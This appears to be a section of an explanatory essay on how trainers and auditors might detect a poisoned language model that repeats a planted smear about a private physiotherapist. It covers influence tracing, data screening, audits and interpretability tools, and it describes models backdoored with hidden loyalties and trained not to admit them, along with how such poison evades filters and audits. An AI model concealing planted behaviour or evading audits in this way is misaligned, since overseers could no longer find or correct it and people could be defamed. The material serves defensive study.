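There is still a reasonable case for optimism. The stranger can't see the company's filters or predict the effect of post-training. The company can also get help from Dora, who wants it to find a smear and can send it proof of her licence as soon as she discovers the claim. With cloaks, the person who knows what is wrong with the data is working against the trainer.

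Acting after the attacker helps a trainer most when someone has reported a false claim, because the trainer can then take time to search the saved data. It helps much less when nobody has noticed the claim, though the trainer can still look for it in the documents, the model's answers or the activity inside the model.

### Searching the documents

A filter such as spectral signatures examines the data in bulk, while influence tracing starts with a particular answer from the model and estimates which training documents made it more likely. Retraining the model without each document in turn would be the most direct method, but it is impractical with a billion documents. Many methods therefore use gradients instead.

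Say z is a training document, a is the false answer about Dora, and L is the model's error. A training step of size s on z changes the parameters by −s∇L(z), which changes the error on the answer by about

−s ∇L(a) · ∇L(z).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z reduced the error and made the model more likely to give that answer. Gradient matching creates this alignment deliberately, so tracing might find concealed poison like that of Wallace and colleagues, which a search for Dora's name would miss.

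*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) explains that tracing might expose harmful data more generally because such data probably has an unusually large influence on harmful answers. It also notes that the computation these methods require limits their use on larger models, although comparing gradients is one of the more efficient approaches. But computing a gradient for every document takes roughly as much work as a complete pass through the training data, so a trainer would want to save compressed gradients during training instead of recomputing them for each complaint.

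Researchers can't easily test tracing on real training data, because nobody knows which documents caused which model behavior. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) therefore used three open models of seven or eight billion parameters and data with three kinds of known bad examples: harmful data, backdoors and contaminated knowledge. The study compared its own method with six others by how highly each ranked the bad examples.

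A test like this assumes that the investigator has a set of bad answers and that something in the data caused them. Dora may have only one answer, and the model may have made it up. Tracing will still produce a ranking, because some documents always score higher than others. Somebody has to read the top documents to tell whether the model invented the claim or learned it. If the model learned it, at least one of them should say that Dora lost her licence. Otherwise, they might be her clinic page and some accurate reports about other physiotherapists who lost theirs.

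*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) still describes finding the most influential training data as a "fundamental open problem". Its method adjusts the model slightly towards the answer and slightly away from it, then measures how much better or worse the model predicts each training document. The paper reports that this outperformed earlier methods on models whose training data is known.

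Different attribution methods can also point to different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. If Dora sued, the company might prefer a method that found no responsible document, while her lawyer might prefer one that pointed to a rival's blog. A court would do better to ask for results from several methods, chosen before anyone had seen those results.

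For someone as obscure as Dora, a plain text search may be more useful than any of this. If only a few dozen documents contain her name, an employee can read them all in an afternoon. It then matters where the documents came from. Thirty comments that new accounts posted in one week look much more suspicious than an old newspaper article with a mistake in it, and comparing copies of the pages from different crawls could show when the comments were added.

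A trainer who has no complaint to investigate could have a language model read the data and flag anything worrying. Lamerton and Roger (2026) tried this in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, using data meant to make models secretly loyal to one politician. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 randomly chosen conversations from each dataset on a five-point scale. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, the figure was three of five, and at about 3%, one of three.

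Lamerton and Roger regard even one correct alarm as useful, since it could start an investigation. But the counts are tiny, and web data would contain far less poison than the study's data. If one document in a million were poisoned, a random sample of 100 would have a 0.01% chance of including any. The poison in this study also encouraged extreme acts, which a monitor can detect without any information about the politician, whereas a poisoned sentence about a physiotherapist's licence would look normal.

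Checking the training data may not be enough, even when the trainer suspects an attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that data filters missed poisoned data meant to make a model favour named figures such as Ronald Reagan, while audits of the trained model sometimes caught the attack.

### Questioning the model

A model audit tests a finished model for planted behaviour. An auditor can do this entirely by asking the model questions, so in principle an outsider can do it. Researchers measure how well audits work by planting a behaviour themselves and seeing whether an auditor can find it.

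Lamerton and Roger did this with Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models behaved normally except in narrow circumstances, where they encouraged users to take harmful actions that would benefit one politician. They did this in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it. The auditors tried five techniques, including asking the model directly about its loyalties, writing the beginning of its reply, and having it write the user's side of the conversation. With each technique, they collected 30 answers per model at each level of knowledge about the attack.

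Auditors who did not know the politician's name found nothing in any of the models with any technique, even when they knew the circumstances that triggered the behaviour. When they knew the name, success rates ranged from 0% to 17%, and asking directly worked best. In models trained on more diluted poison, no technique exceeded about 3%. The samples were small, with the 17% representing five answers out of 30, and a technique that failed in all 30 attempts could still have a true success rate of nearly 10%.

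The loyal models showed their loyalty only with both the right politician and the right circumstances. A smear against Dora should be easier to find once the auditor has her name, because it is meant to appear whenever somebody asks about her. But the results suggest that general questions about hidden loyalties or grudges are unlikely to reveal the smear.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds full conversations with a model. Even when given the politician's identity and the circumstances, Petri brought out the planted behaviour in only 40% to 50% of conversations. The smallest model gave similar answers in 70% of conversations before it was trained to be loyal, so an auditor who looked only at its answers would have wrongly flagged it as loyal.

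Comparing the politician with others gave clearer evidence. In one test of the seven-billion-parameter model, the auditors knew the triggering circumstances, and the loyal behaviour appeared in 18% of answers about the politician and 4% to 8% of answers about four others. When Petri had only the politician's name, the comparison showed no meaningful difference. Lamerton and Roger conclude that an auditor could in principle test every plausible combination of person and circumstances, but that there are too many for this to be practical.

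Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of planted behaviours in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI investigator then questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it made ten final guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

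The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many different openings of texts for the suspect model to continue outside its usual chat format. Without extra tools, the investigator could often find behaviours that appeared in everyday answers, such as flattery. Narrower behaviours were harder to find. In ordinary chat, the investigator rarely noticed when a model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When a tool made two of the models write users' messages, they wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then found the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts.

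The same trick might expose a smear if the attacker had planted questions about Dora in the post-training data, because the model might then write questions about her. It seems less likely to work if the smear came from web pages.

Models trained on documents that described the behaviour were much easier to audit than models trained on example conversations. Averaged across the tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time for the easiest group of document-trained models and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and then had stronger training against confessing. This is mildly encouraging for Dora, since a smear from the web would also come from documents. But each document-trained model learned from 40,000 documents about its behaviour, far more than a stranger is likely to get into a web crawl.

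Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a suspicion is much easier than coming up with the right one. Dora can easily come up with the right one because she knows which name to ask about and which answers are false, but an auditor who has never heard of her knows neither.

Developers also test their own audits. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists one such test from January 2026, "Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur". The saboteurs were models trained to work openly against the company, which is very different from planting a narrow smear. No published exercise seems to have searched for planted claims about ordinary people.

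### Looking inside the model

Auditors with access to a model's internal activity might find a planted association even when the model's answers don't reveal it. Results so far are mixed. In *AuditBench*, five tools of this kind raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with ordinary chat. One tool, meant to make the models more honest, lowered the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because the models began reporting faults they did not have.

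Some tools did help in particular cases. One group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one of these models, the investigator found this behaviour in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activity into recognisable topics. The autoencoder showed activity related to government and regulation, so the investigator asked about those subjects. With the better questioning tools, however, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts.

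A newer approach translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. One turns the numbers inside a language model into a written description, and the other is trained to recover the numbers from the description alone. If the recovery succeeds, the description must have contained much of the information in the numbers. In a test with a deliberately misaligned model, investigators with this tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

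An auditor might look at the descriptions of a model's activity as it processes Dora's name. A mention of a lost licence would be a useful clue, especially if the model's answers were evasive. But the training rewards descriptions that let the second model recover the numbers, and does not directly reward accuracy. Even an accurate description would show only what the model associates with Dora, not whether the association is true or who put it there.

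Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons in models before and after fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors. The comparison requires the model from before fine-tuning, which developers normally have but outsiders often do not. They also found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. If the same applies to a smear, a company might stop its chatbot from repeating the claim in ordinary conversation while leaving it in the model, where an unusual question could bring it out.

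Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work with nearer-term safety benefits. Monitors based on the team's methods are already in use, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. Nanda, Engels and colleagues had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

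One of Lindsey's reasons for the shift is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. This matters less for smears, since a false claim about Dora usually does no harm until it appears in an answer. But a model that sorts job applications could rank hers low because of something it learned about her, without mentioning it. Internal monitoring might be the only way to catch that from a single application, although an auditor could submit the same application under different names.

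### Checking a million people

Suppose a developer decides to check its model for smears against a million private people. Asking 20 questions about each would take 20 million answers, which a large company could afford. Suppose also that 20 of these people really are targets, and that the test catches 90% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would find

20 × 0.9 = 18

of the targets and miss two. It would also flag

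999,980 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

people whom nobody had targeted. Only 18 of about 10,018 alarms would be real, or one in 557. If an employee spent half an hour on each alarm, the review would take about 5,000 hours.

The 1% false alarm rate matches the rate reported in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) for a monitor that looks for harmful requests in conversations with Claude, a different and probably easier task. At that rate, the monitor flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged. For half the alarms about smears to be real, the smear test could wrongly flag only about one person in 56,000.

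A second test with the same error rates would reduce the alarms to about 16 real ones and 100 false ones, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. They probably wouldn't be, because the people the first test wrongly flagged would include many about whom the model had invented something damaging, and some whose real misconduct was in the news. A second test would likely flag the same people.

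The test would also have to tell planted claims from ordinary errors. Chatbots get so many details wrong about obscure people that a test that flagged every false statement would probably flag far more than 1% of them.

Dora avoids the 10,000 false alarms by checking only her own name. She knows whether she lost her licence, so she can recognise a false claim and ask for a correction, but she can't tell whether somebody planted it. Suppose the model produces a serious false accusation by chance against one person in 1,000, and repeats the planted claims about all 20 targets. If all million people checked their own names, about 1,020 would find a false accusation, and only about 2% of those accusations would be planted.

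Her circumstances could change that figure considerably. If a former employee had threatened to ruin her reputation online, she might put the chance of a successful attack at 1% before asking the chatbot anything. After finding a false accusation, she should put it at

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 91%.

A trainer could use the same reasoning to decide which cases to investigate first, starting with people who report both a false claim and a reason to suspect someone.

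Dora cares less about the cause than about getting the claim removed, but the company needs to know whether the next model could learn the claim from web pages.

### Telling poison from error

Dated versions of a model can show when a claim first appeared. The company could ask each saved version about Dora 100 times, with web search off. Suppose the two versions from 2025 never mention a lost licence, but the first version of 2026 mentions it in 60 answers and the next in 58. The company would then look first at pages added to the training data between the second and third versions. Companies also change their training methods between versions, and a new method might make a model guess more often, so the result is not conclusive. An outsider can run the test only if the old versions are still available.

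Comparing Dora with similar people helps to rule out the possibility that the model is just guessing. The company could ask the same questions about 200 other physiotherapists with about as many web pages as she has. If the claim of a lost licence also appears in answers about many of them, the model is probably inventing it. If it appears in 60% of answers about Dora and 1% of answers about the others, the likely cause is something specific to her. A model can occasionally repeat the same wrong guess about one person, and the comparison would roughly show how often this happens.

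The strongest evidence comes from retraining without the suspect sources. Full retraining would be too expensive for most complaints, but the company could take the last model version that did not produce the claim and continue training it on the newer data, once with the suspect pages and once without them. Two training runs can differ by chance, so the company should do a third run that leaves out the same number of unrelated pages. If the claim disappears only when the suspect pages are left out, they almost certainly caused it. If it still appears without them, it may be a hallucination, or the company may have missed a few copies.

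The table shows what each check would typically find.

| Check | Planted claim | Honest mistake on several websites | Invented claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older versions of the model | Claim absent until the pages appeared | Claim absent until the pages appeared | Claim may come and go |
| Questions about similar people | Claim specific to Dora | Claim specific to Dora | Others often get similar claims |
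| Retraining without the pages | Claim disappears | Claim disappears | Claim remains |
| History of the pages | Often sudden, with few real authors | Leads back to an original mistake | No page makes the claim |

The first three checks can distinguish a claim the model learned from one it invented, but they can't distinguish a smear from an honest mistake. For example, a local paper may have confused Dora with another physiotherapist, and three websites may have copied the story. Only the history of the pages could show this, and copies from different crawls would give only part of it. Finding out whether thirty comments came from one person would require account records from the sites that published them, and those sites may have deleted the records long before the model came out.
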